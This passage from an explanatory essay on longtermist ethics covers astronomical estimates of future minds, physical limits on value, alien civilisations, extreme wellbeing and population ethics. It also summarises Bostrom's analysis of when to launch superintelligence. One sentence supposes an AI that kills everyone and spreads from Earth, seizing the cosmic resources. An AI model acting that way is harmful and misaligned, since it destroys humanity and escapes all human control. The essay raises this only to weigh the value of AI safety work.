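where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree. At room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 joules every second, enough to erase about 10^47 bits. Arbital's figure of 10^42 operations per second for each star, the same as Bostrom's in 2003, is therefore a hundred thousand times below this theoretical maximum if each operation erases one bit.

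The number of minds a star could support depends on how much computation each mind needs. Arbital gives a figure of 10^16 operations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 100 operations per connection per second, with the caveat that 100 operations are probably too few to simulate a connection faithfully. Bostrom's total for the whole future is at least 10^85 operations, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to his book. Dividing this by 10^58 lives gives 10^27 operations per life, or about 3 × 10^17 per second for a century. At that rate, a star like the Sun could support between 10^24 and 10^30 minds at once, depending on how close its computers came to Landauer's limit.

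Like Bostrom's 2003 calculation, the digital estimate of 10^58 lives counts only if simulated minds can be conscious. But even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that they can be, the expected number is still 10^56 lives.

Temperature could matter more than anything else, because erasing a bit takes less energy when the computer is colder. The background radiation in space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and as the universe expands, that should fall to about 10^−30 degrees in 1.4 trillion years. A civilisation that stored its energy until then might do about 10^30 times as much computing with it. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since hardware may never work reliably at such temperatures, and he notes that other researchers have questioned whether waiting would help. If it would, a civilisation that waited could do about 10^20 times as much computing with one galaxy as it could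 with all 20 billion galaxies at today's temperature.

| Assumption | Range | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Stars within reach | 10^18 to 10^23 | 5 |
| Operations per second from one star | 10^42 to 10^47 | 5 |
| Operations per second for one mind | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 1.5 |
| Energy source: starlight, or matter falling into black holes | under 0.1% to 5.7% of mass | about 2 |
| Temperature of the computers | 2.7 to 10^−30 degrees | 30 |
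| Biological people only, or digital minds as well (Bostrom's minimum estimates) | 10^35 to 10^58 lives | 23 |

The rows overlap, so the figures in the last column can't be added together. But on the linear view, disagreements about astronomy matter far less than disagreements about computers and consciousness.

### Whether physics puts a limit on value

Even on a linear view, value has an upper limit in practice, because the number of accessible stars is finite. *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) defends the stronger claim that, unless current physics is wrong in particular ways, the value at stake in any decision is finite on practically every theory of value.

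They first argue that exponential economic growth can't last. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year, it would be 10^860 times its present size in 100,000 years, but in that time nobody could travel much farther than the other side of the Milky Way. Suppose people immediately turned all the mass in and around the galaxy into 4 × 10^40 human beings, and each produced as much every year as the whole world does now. Even that would be a return of only about 0.1 per cent a year, over the 100,000 years, on everything humanity could invest today. Over longer periods, the resources within reach grow at most with the cube of time, as in Tarsney's model, and exponential growth eventually outpaces that.

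Their general argument treats value as a guide to choice. Matter in a finite region can be arranged in only finitely many ways, so the best arrangement can be only finitely many steps better than the worst. Some people would object that certain goods are infinitely better than others, as a human life may be infinitely better than any number of bananas. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can represent even this preference. Suppose A always matters more than B, B always matters more than C, and the universe has room for at most M of each. Then the formula

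U = N_C + (M + 1) × N_B + (M + 1)² × N_A

ranks every combination correctly, where each N is the quantity of that good. (Their preprint has M² + 1 in the last term, which is slightly too small. If M is 1, it ranks one B and one C above one A.)

Gambles are harder, because someone might prefer any chance of saving a life, however small, to a guaranteed banana. Finite values can't represent that preference if probabilities can be as small as we like. Sandberg and Manheim therefore argue for a smallest meaningful probability. If a man thinks his chance of receiving $100 billion is 10^−100, no bank statement or newspaper report could convince him that the money had arrived. They find it absurd to choose an option for the sake of an outcome one could never come to believe had happened, and suggest ignoring any probability too small for all the evidence in the visible universe to overcome.

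Another objection is that our current physics may be wrong. Sandberg and Manheim answer that new theories have usually placed tighter limits on what can happen, but they accept a small probability that infinite value is possible. For someone who simply maximises expected value, even that small probability makes the expected total infinite. Sandberg and Manheim question whether anyone should reason this way about a bet on the laws of nature that nobody can repeat or hedge.

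Random fluctuations might keep producing minds forever after the universe has run down. If these minds matter, the universe may contain infinite value, but nothing anyone does now can change how many there will be. That is a reason to leave them out of our decisions, and it applies equally to regions beyond our reach. People who think their choices should take account of beings they cannot affect will not accept this reason.

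The physicists Krauss and Starkman conclude in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that no civilisation can last for ever if dark energy keeps a constant density, though they leave open the possibility that some unusual feature of space and time could provide an escape.

If Sandberg and Manheim are right, value on a linear view has a physical limit, but it rises linearly with resources up to that limit. A physical limit also protects less well against fanaticism than a bounded view does, because it protects only people who are certain enough of the physics.

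### If someone else would use the stars

Bostrom's figure of 10^58 lives assumes there are no other civilisations in the observable universe. If there are others, they might still produce something of value with some of the resources humanity left behind.

Armstrong and Sandberg also calculate how many galaxies a civilisation could have reached us from: 2.6 million if it set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 390 million if it set out five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light. As far as anyone knows, none has arrived, which suggests that expanding civilisations are rare or started recently. Our failure to see any is weaker evidence about distant ones, because Ord shows that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light becomes visible only after it has covered half the distance to the observer. One spreading at almost the speed of light would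 arrive almost as soon as anyone could see it.

The economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model explains both why we see no other civilisations and why humanity appeared so early. Suppose a planet has to pass through n very unlikely steps before a technological civilisation can appear on it. The chance that it has done so by time t then grows roughly as t^n. With six steps, doubling the time makes the chance 64 times as large, so most civilisations should appear late. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, a forum post, puts humanity among the first 1 per cent of civilisations of its type that would ever exist if nothing stopped the later ones. In Hanson's model, "grabby" civilisations spread quickly and take over the planets where later ones would have evolved, so a civilisation like ours has to appear before they arrive.

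Olson and Ord model this kind of expansion in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021). In their model, each civilisation spreads at a constant speed until it meets another or the expansion of space isolates it. The fraction of civilisations at humanity's stage that go on to expand is q, so evidence about q is also evidence about humanity's own chances of expanding. Neighbours would also limit what we could gain by surviving. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016), Olson finds that almost any expanding civilisation we could plausibly detect would cut off part of our own future territory.

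*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, a 2025 forum post, estimates that if humanity never spread into space, other civilisations would eventually take at least 84 per cent of its share. The estimate assumes some form of evidential decision theory, which treats a person's choice as evidence about what similar people choose elsewhere. This gives extra weight to worlds with many civilisations like ours, where civilisations are also closer together. Someone who rejects that theory, or thinks the unlikely steps make civilisations much rarer, has no reason to accept the 84 per cent figure.

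The loss also depends on what the others would do with the resources. If they recover a share r, and each unit is worth s times as much in their hands as in humanity's, then

share of humanity's value lost through extinction = 1 − r × s

If r is 0.84, extinction loses 16 per cent of the value if other civilisations use resources as well as humanity would, and 58 per cent if they use them half as well. If they use them 20 per cent better, extinction increases the value very slightly. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the introduction to the same series, uses the name "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" for the claim that other civilisations would use resources about as well as humanity. The series gives only preliminary reasons for this claim, starting from the idea that humanity is probably typical.

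The value of s depends on how aliens compare with what humanity would actually do, and MacAskill expects surviving humans to achieve less than a tenth of the best feasible value. If he is right, aliens could waste more than nine-tenths of their resources and still match us, so s need not be close to zero even if aliens would waste nearly everything by human standards.

Even if both hypotheses are right, a loss of 16 per cent is less than one order of magnitude smaller than a total loss. On the linear view, the best achievable future would still add the value of 1.6 × 10^21 star systems, and reducing extinction risk would still be worth an astronomical amount. The presence of aliens would cut that value by a factor of a billion only if r × s were within a billionth of 1.

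The comparison with trajectory change changes more. If all of this century's risk were extinction risk, MacAskill's ratio of 36 between perfecting Flourishing and perfecting Surviving would rise to 225, because the gain from survival would be only 16 per cent as large. The series suggests a similar shift in priorities, from preventing extinction towards making sure that any civilisation humanity sends into space has good aims. But this reduction doesn't apply to much of the risk from AI. An AI that killed everyone and then spread from Earth would take the resources itself and keep other civilisations out, so preventing that would be worth as much as before.

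## How much better a life or an experience could be

The value of a civilisation depends on how good its lives are as well as on how many it supports. Suppose humanity never left the Earth, but each of eight billion people had a life a thousand times as good as the average life now. On the total view, a century of that civilisation would be worth 1,000 present-world centuries. If lives can be that good, the future could be vastly better than the present without being vastly larger. (A low upper limit on value would still cap the gain, because the limit applies to total wellbeing, wherever it comes from.)

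Better lives may also require more resources, so a civilisation with limited resources should care about value per unit of matter and energy. Forethought calls whatever produces the most value per unit "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer that generates as much pleasure as possible per joule. Extremity of the Best is the thesis that the most efficient use of resources produces far more value per unit than almost any other likely use.

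### What the thesis compares

Forethought's precise version of Extremity of the Best covers all the ways survivors might use resources, each weighted by its probability. A use is near-best if it is at least 90 per cent as efficient as the most efficient likely use. It is ordinary if it does some good but is less than 90 per cent as efficient as a use at the 99.9th percentile. The claim is true if ordinary uses are, on average, less than a thousandth as efficient as near-best ones.

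People choose what to make, so the uses of matter they are likely to choose are a tiny and unusual selection of the possible ones. General Motors produces working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is probably worthless, but that doesn't establish the thesis.

It also isn't enough to show that efficiency has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. In the invented example below, no use is harmful, efficiency follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve), and nothing exceeds the 99.99th percentile.

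| Efficiency one standard deviation above the median, on the log scale (median = 1) | Near-best uses ÷ ordinary uses |
|---|---|
| 2.7 | 24 |
| 7.4 | 260 |
| 20 | 1,400 |

The lognormal distribution has a heavy tail in every row, but the thesis is true only in the last row. We have no measurements to show which row is closest to the truth. The real distribution would also include harmful uses, and physical limits on computation would probably cap it.

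Lives could get much better even if the thesis is false, because it compares the best future uses of resources with other future uses, and both could be far better than anything today. The thesis would be false, for example, if ordinary future uses were 100 times as efficient as today's and the best were 1,000 times as efficient. If the thesis is true, a civilisation that doesn't aim for the best will probably miss nearly all the available value, which is why Forethought considers the thesis as a possible argument for Dichotomy.

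### How much human experiences differ

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. The novelist Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, said that a few seconds of the bliss it brought him could be worth ten years of life. Taken literally, this means that each second of a five-second episode could be worth about 60 million ordinary seconds. But neither man had to make the trade, and both were writers describing the most intense moments of their lives.

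In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) tried to get more systematic evidence. They hypothesize that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that such extremes are common enough to matter for policy. On the rival view, the range is at most about tenfold, or anything beyond that is too rare to matter.

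In 2019, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy paid people $1.75 each on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to describe their most pleasurable and most painful experiences. Respondents scored their top experiences from 0 to 10, then said how many times as intense the top one was as the second. Of the 110 responses, 13 seemed to come from bots or people who weren't taking the survey seriously. Removing these and other unclear answers left 77 usable ratios for pain and 77 for pleasure.

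| Most intense ÷ second most intense | Pain | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | 2 |
| Middle half of answers | 1.5 to 5 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| Mean | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Highest | 50 | 99 |

These figures leave out six answers of 100 or more, five of them about pain.

If intensity halved with every step down from the top, seven steps would cover a hundredfold range. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think it would be hard to fit a lifetime of experiences into fewer steps. But they didn't ask about mild experiences, and the gap between someone's two most extreme memories may be much larger than the gaps between less extreme ones.

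They also simulated people who each remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. A lognormal distribution of experiences matched the survey better than a bell curve did. But they rescaled the ratios to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the match is in the shape of the distribution, not the size of the ratios.

The greatest weakness is that people may not be able to put numbers on their feelings. About one in six of those who gave usable ratios had scored their second most intense experience above their most intense one. The scores also suggest much smaller differences than the ratios do. For pain, the median scores were 9.6 and 8.0, a ratio of 1.2, but the median ratio people gave when asked directly was 2.

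Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people run out of room near the top of the scale, so the step from 9 to 10 may represent a tenfold increase or more. Another explanation is that people exaggerate when asked how many times worse an experience was. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy recommend that future surveys test how prone each respondent is to exaggerate.

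The creators of some pain scales also describe enormous differences in pain. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings from personal experience, equated ten honey bee stings with one harvester ant sting, and ten harvester ant stings with one bullet ant sting. This is one person's judgement, and a sting equated with ten others may not be ten times as intense.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it only weakly supports Extremity of the Best. A hundredfold range between the mildest and most intense human experiences is much smaller than a thousandfold gap between the best uses of resources and the average of the others. The thesis would also depend on there being minds that can feel much more than humans do.

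### Whether feelings level off

Research on perception seems to point the other way. By Weber's law, the smallest change in a stimulus that people can notice is proportional to the stimulus. Someone who can just tell 10 kilograms from 11 would need about 10 extra kilograms to notice a change from 100. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner inferred that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If each noticeable step takes 10 per cent more stimulus and every step adds equally to the sensation, then

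sensation = ln(stimulus ÷ threshold) ÷ ln 1.1

A stimulus 100 times the threshold is then 48 steps up. A sensation ten times as strong would require a stimulus 10^20 times the threshold. If pleasure works this way, extra resources would soon add almost nothing to it.

Berkovich and Meiran (2024), in *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber's Law*, found that feelings do follow Weber's law, but which feelings follow it depends on the question. When they asked about positive feelings, pleasant feelings followed the law and unpleasant ones did not. When they asked about negative feelings, the results were reversed. *Bumpy ride ahead* describes their laboratory's method, in which people press a key to report whether something feels pleasant or unpleasant, and the researchers fit a mathematical model to the answers and reaction times. The participants in the 2024 study were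 undergraduates without depression, and such a task is unlikely to produce anything like Dostoevsky's bliss.

Weber's law describes how well people can tell intensities apart, not how strong each one feels. Fechner's logarithm also assumes that every noticeable step adds the same amount of feeling. In 1957, after studying how people rate intensity directly, the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens concluded that sensation grows as a power of the stimulus, with an exponent that varies widely between senses. With an exponent of 0.5, a stimulus 100 times as strong feels ten times as strong, and another hundredfold increase multiplies the feeling by ten again.

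*Two Neuroscience Laws Governing How We Sense the World Finally United* (Simons Foundation, 2024) describes a theory that reconciles the two laws by accounting for random variation in the brain's responses. People notice a change only when it is larger than this variation. If the variation grows with the sensation, a large increase in sensation can be hard to notice.

Experience could also level off within each kind while differing enormously between kinds. For example, suppose the value of an experience is

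c × ln(1 + x)

where x is the amount of whatever causes it and c depends on the kind of experience. Going from x = 1 to x = 2 makes any experience about 1.6 times as good. But if c is 1 for eating ice cream and 1,000 for holding one's newborn child, holding the child is 1,000 times as good as eating the ice cream when x is the same. Holding twins is still less than twice as good as holding one baby, as Forethought suggests. A civilisation that wanted better lives would then gain much more from discovering new kinds of experience than from intensifying familiar ones.

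### Ten years at your best, or three days of something better

Forethought offers two choices for testing how much better the best possible experience could be. Both include a guarantee of ten years in which every moment is as good as the best experiences of your life. The alternatives are:

- A gamble: a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years with no net wellbeing, so that you would be indifferent between living them and being unconscious.
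- A short peak: three days of the best possible experience for certain, followed by the rest of the ten years with no net wellbeing.

If the best possible experience is b times as good as your own best, a 0.1% chance of it is better than a guarantee of your own best only if b is above 1,000. Three days of it are better than ten years of your own best only if b is above about 1,200, since three days are about 1/1,200 of ten years. Forethought finds that your own best seems the better choice in both cases, or that the answer is at least unclear. This suggests that, by our present preferences, the best possible experience is at most about a thousand times as good as our best.

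Using both choices helps separate the value of the experience from attitudes to risk. Someone might refuse the gamble only because it will probably fail, but that isn't a reason to refuse the three days. Some people might refuse the three days because they dislike the thought of a life that peaks in its first week, which wouldn't affect their view of the gamble. Forethought has also found in informal polls that people generally wouldn't accept a 50 per cent chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, though many of them may refuse simply because they don't want to die.

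These preferences are weaker evidence against Extremity of the Best than they seem. The choices use the best experiences of your life as the baseline, while the thesis uses an average ordinary use of resources. If your best moments are 20 times as good as that average, the best possible experience has to be only 50 times as good as your best moments to be 1,000 times as good as the average. Someone could believe it is that good and still choose the guarantee both times. People may also be unable to imagine what they would be giving up.

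### Minds that evolution did not design

Evolution shaped human feelings to help people survive and reproduce, so there is no reason to expect our best experiences to be close to the best possible. An animal can lose all its future offspring within a minute by staying in a fire, but it can't gain nearly as many in a minute of eating or mating. That would explain why it is much easier to cause people terrible pain than intense joy. Engineers designing a new mind would not face this constraint, and might make its joys as intense as the worst human pains.

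Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, asks what this would mean for the total balance of pleasure and pain. He imagines computers designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy (hedonium) or as much pain as possible (dolorium). If a civilisation used a significant share of its resources for either, the feelings of every human and animal on Earth would hardly affect the total. The balance would be approximately

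energy for hedonium × pleasure per joule − energy for dolorium × pain per joule

Shulman assumes by default that a joule could produce as much pleasure as pain, since both seem to make similar demands on memory, attention and decision-making. The balance is then positive if hedonium gets more energy than dolorium, and he thinks quite weak benevolence could be enough for that. If a joule could produce ten times as much pain as pleasure, hedonium would need more than ten times as much energy as dolorium for the balance to be positive.

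A commenter on Shulman's post objects that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pain may be intrinsically easier to produce than pleasure. Shulman replies that evolution linked pain to damage because the link was useful, and engineers don't have to copy it. *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, objects that pleasure may consist mainly in the relief of needs and desires. If so, no experience is better than complete contentment, and no mind, however well designed, could feel pleasure as intense as the worst suffering.

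Knutsson (2017) doubts that Shulman's question has a clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride takes less energy to produce, which nobody can answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each. One of the main proposals for measuring pleasure and pain is to count just-noticeable differences, but a machine built to go through as many noticeable steps of pain as possible might not seem to suffer especially badly. Knutsson also points out that the largest total of pleasure might come from many mild pleasures, so the most efficient hardware need not produce intense ones.

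Engineers may be able to increase wellbeing in ways other than making feelings more intense. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) calls a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing a "super-beneficiary". It lists nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, including needing few resources to reproduce and live, thinking fast, and not getting bored. For example, if the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

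Cheap reproduction and low living costs, though, mainly allow more lives rather than better ones. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticises Shulman and Bostrom for blurring this difference. Speed is similar. A mind running 1,000 times as fast as a human could experience 1,000 years in one, but Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of hardware to rise at first almost in proportion to speed. The faster mind would therefore have more well-being than a human for the same money only if it were already cheaper to run or happier at normal speed.

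Shulman and Bostrom also ask how wellbeing changes with the size of a mind. Suppose a mind's wellbeing is proportional to its cost raised to the power a. If a is 0.5, a fixed budget produces ten times as much wellbeing when each mind costs a hundredth as much, so the best use is a vast number of tiny minds. If a is 1.5, the same tenfold gain comes from making each mind cost 100 times as much, so the best use is a few giant ones. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship changed in some special way near our own size, which Shulman and Bostrom find a little suspicious.

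It is unclear whether anyone would build super-beneficiaries. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts on AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects. They asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate what share of all digital welfare, ten years after its creation, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5 per cent and the most common was zero.

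Some respondents saw little commercial reason to build such minds, or thought wellbeing would grow more slowly than computing power. Others doubted that "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. But some thought a few such minds could account for most of the total. Ten years is very short compared with the future of civilisation, so the low median is weak evidence about what people might build in later centuries.

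### Why the answer depends on what makes a life good

Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that its experiences are pleasant. On this view, if pleasure has a common unit and far more intense pleasures are possible, a life can be far better. The comparison is harder under other theories of wellbeing.

According to preference satisfactionism, people's lives go well when they get what they want. Creating wellbeing might then take very few resources, because engineers could design a mind whose only wish is for the universe to contain at least fourteen stars. Some versions of the theory would exclude such an odd preference. But engineers could also give digital minds more familiar desires, for friendship or achievement, and use few resources to satisfy them in virtual reality.

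Comparing the strength of different beings' preferences is difficult. On the standard account in decision theory, multiplying all of someone's utilities by 1,000 changes none of their choices, so utilities measure only how strong a preference is relative to that person's other preferences. In this invented example, 0 stands for never existing.

| | Best present human life | A far better life |
|---|---|---|
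| Human | 1 | 2 |
| Digital mind | 1 | 1,000 |

If the best present human life is worth the same to both beings, the digital mind gets 500 times as much value from the far better life as the human does. If we instead set each being's highest value equal, both get the same value from the far better life, and the best present human life is worth far less to the digital mind than to the human. Each being would make the same choices on either scale, so we can't use their choices to determine which scale is right. Giving every being the same range would also count a thermostat's preferences, if it has any, as much as a person's.

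Objective-list theories hold that things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement also make a life better. Digital minds could perhaps have more and deeper friendships than humans can, or carry out far more elaborate projects. But nobody has a unit for measuring these goods either, so it is hard to see how anyone could establish whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is more than 1,000 times as good as enjoying a sunset.

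Most philosophers who accept several basic goods count pleasure among them, as Pummer (2017) notes, so extreme pleasure could matter on their views too. How much it matters depends on how the goods combine. Suppose a life has 1 unit each of pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and engineers raise the pleasure to 1,000 units. The life becomes 334 times as good if its value is the sum of the three goods, but no better if its value depends only on the smallest of them.

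Forethought is agnostic about Extremity of the Best, even if hedonism is true. Averaging over the possibilities again depends on the choice of scale, so it doesn't settle the question. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the best uses are 10 times as efficient as ordinary ones, a 9 per cent chance that they are 1,000 times as efficient, a 0.9 per cent chance that they are 100,000 times as efficient, and so on. If ordinary uses have the same value in every case, these possibilities add 9, 90, 900 and so on to the average value of the best use, which grows without limit. If the best use has the same value in every case instead, it is only about 11 times as good as the average ordinary use.

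## Whether vast possible value gives us a reason to act

Someone can agree that humanity could fill billions of galaxies with excellent lives and still see no great loss in leaving them empty, because if humanity dies out, the people who would have lived there will never exist to miss anything. Others would regret the loss but wouldn't give up much for a tiny chance of preventing it, or aren't sure that such a large future would be much better than a modest one.

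### Whether it is good to create happy people

Few people think a couple makes the world worse by deciding against a third child, even if the child would have been happy. According to the intuition of neutrality, creating a happy person is neither good nor bad in itself. This intuition fits person-affecting views, on which one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The simplest version counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this version, the future lives in Bostrom's and Newberry's estimates add nothing to the case for preventing extinction.

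The intuition is hard to state consistently. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with a much better life. If adding a child leaves the world exactly as good as before, then both outcomes with a child are as good as having no child, so they are equally good, even though the much better life is better for the child.

A defender can reply that the world with the child is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes other comparisons unclear too. Suppose a policy slightly harms everyone now alive and also brings a billion happy people into existence. If we can't rank adding the billion people against not adding them, we probably can't rank the whole policy against doing nothing, so the view may no longer imply that the policy makes things worse.

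Suffering raises a different problem for neutrality, because most people who find the view attractive still think it is bad to create someone whose life will be full of misery. New lives can then count against the future but never in its favour. If one in a million of the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's Earth-only estimate were miserable, that would be ten billion lives, more than the number of people extinction would kill today. To avoid concluding that survival is bad, a defender of neutrality has to let happy lives outweigh some of the miserable ones, which gives up part of the intuition.

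*Astronomical Waste* points out that any action with a large effect on the future will change which sperm fertilise which eggs, and so which people exist. If a policy leaves the world of 2300 poor and polluted, its inhabitants can't complain that another policy would have made them better off, because under that policy they would never have existed. On the simplest person-affecting view, their poverty is therefore no reason against the policy that caused it. We could instead compare how well off the people of 2300 would be under each policy, whoever they are, but then our reason for choosing one would no longer depend on what is better for any particular person.

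### What people now alive could gain

Bostrom assumed in 2003 that extinction would cost each person now alive about 40 years of life. For eight billion people, that is 320 billion years, or 0.4 present-world centuries. He thought a loss of this size was comparable to the losses from poverty, hunger and disease, so on a person-affecting view preventing extinction would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

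The loss is much larger if some people now alive could live long enough to be part of a civilisation spread across the stars. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1 per cent, given how often technological forecasts fail. If everyone now alive could have a billion years of life as good as life today, survival would be worth ten million present-world centuries to them, and a 1 per cent chance of that would be worth 100,000.

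These figures assume that extra years, unlike extra money, keep their value. Bostrom saw no clear reason why longer lives and greater mental powers should lose value as money does.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out a more cautious version. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human abilities and could, among other things, cure ageing. He assumes that without it people have 40 more years on average. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, and so could expect to live about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

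(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means whenever x is below 97 per cent. Bostrom also gives a more general formula that allows for changes in the quality of life. The last row below extends it by discounting future years at 3 per cent a year, a rate he uses elsewhere in the paper.

| If the launch succeeds | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life | 97% |
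| 1,400 years, each twice as good | 98.6% |
| 60 years of life | 33% |
| 60 years, each twice as good | 67% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |

The 97 per cent figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever. Waiting while the technology becomes safer is often better than either, and Bostrom compares choosing when to launch to a heart patient choosing when to have a risky operation. In most of his models, the best delay is at most a few years. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the actual system. He doesn't treat the result as a policy recommendation, and he leaves future generations out of the calculation.

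Delay does serious harm on this view because about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If a launch would otherwise probably succeed, one percentage point of extra safety would therefore justify a delay of up to about 15 months. On the total view, it would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

The possibility of very long lives also strengthens the case for reducing existential risk less than it seems to. On the earlier figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety saves an expected 80,000 people now alive, while the same money would save 200,000 directly. If everyone who survives has the same chance of living for 1,400 years, both benefits grow in the same proportion, and saving lives directly is still two and a half times as good. The possibility of long lives does strengthen the case for saving people, whether through AI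 safety or directly, over making their present lives more comfortable.

Bostrom considers the "full cup" view, that people would gain little from living past 70 or so, which sets a low upper limit on the value of a single life. If it were right, the young would have much more to lose from a launch than the old, and the best launch date would be considerably later. He suspects the view appeals to people mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. Even so, in one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds were willing to give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

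### Other ways of counting new lives

Some views give new lives value without simply adding up their wellbeing. On a critical-level view, as Moorhouse and MacAskill define it, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, c. For n lives,

V = (v₁ − c) + (v₂ − c) + … + (vₙ − c)

so a life that is worth living but falls below c makes the outcome worse. On a variable-value view, the value of a population depends on both its total and its average wellbeing. The formula OscarD proposed, average wellbeing × f(number of individuals), is one example.

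The table applies these views to Bostrom's 10^16 future lives on Earth. In this illustration, an average present life has a wellbeing of 1, the critical level is 0.5, and f levels off at a trillion lives.

| Value of survival, in present-world centuries | Future lives 0.4 times as good as now | As good as now | Twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 500,000 | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
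| Critical-level view | −250,000 | 1.25 million | 3.75 million |
| Variable-value view | 50 | 125 | 250 |
| Only people now alive count, with normal lifespans | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On a critical-level view, the value of survival is still very large in magnitude, but it is positive only if future lives are good enough. If those lives are twice as good as lives now, survival is worth more present-world centuries than on the total view. This is because subtracting 0.5 from every life halves the value of a present-world century but reduces the value of the future by only a quarter.

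The length of lives also matters. If the critical level for a whole life is ten happy years, a digital mind that runs for one happy year and then stops counts as −9. A civilisation of such minds would have negative value even if none of them suffered, and adding more of them would make it worse.

The main objection to a critical level is that it can imply that creating miserable lives is better than creating lives worth living. With c at 0.5, adding 100 people whose lives are worth living, at 0.4 each, changes the total by −10. Adding five people whose lives are worse than nothing, at −1 each, changes it by −7.5, so it would be better to create the five.

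On the variable-value view, survival is worth 10,000 times less than on the total view, because extra people add little value after the first few trillion lives. Improving lives still matters, since doubling average wellbeing doubles the value of the whole future. But if a very large population exists elsewhere in the universe, both this view and the average view rank human futures much as a critical-level view would, with the critical level set at that population's average wellbeing.

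### Tiny chances of enormous goods

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade makes the prize ten times as large and cuts its probability by a thousandth.

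| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.00005 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 × 10^−22 |

Each trade looks like an excellent deal, but anyone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. If betterness is transitive, someone who thinks every trade is an improvement must think the last ticket is better than the first. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Someone who refuses one of the trades is timid, because they think that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability. The only other option is to deny transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every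 theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of these three features.

People who maximise expected value are fanatical if they treat value as unbounded and timid if they treat it as bounded. Suppose the value of extra years follows the exponential curve from the start, with H set to 1,000 happy years. The dying person should then stop after four trades, with a 99.6 per cent chance of 10,000 years, and refuse a 99.5 per cent chance of a longer life, however long.

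Stopping there seems sensible, but timidity has odd results in other cases. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, someone chooses between two gambles on a fair coin. One gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion years already come extremely close to the upper limit on value, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years.

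An upper limit on value doesn't always prevent long-shot bets either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that earlier generations faked the records of a happy past. If the records are true, the world has almost reached the limit and further improvements add little value. Suppose that x on the exponential curve is 10 if the records are true and 0 if they are fake, and that the chance they are fake is one in a thousand. Then a benefit that goes to one citizen in 20 only if the records are fake is better than the same benefit going to every citizen only if they are true.

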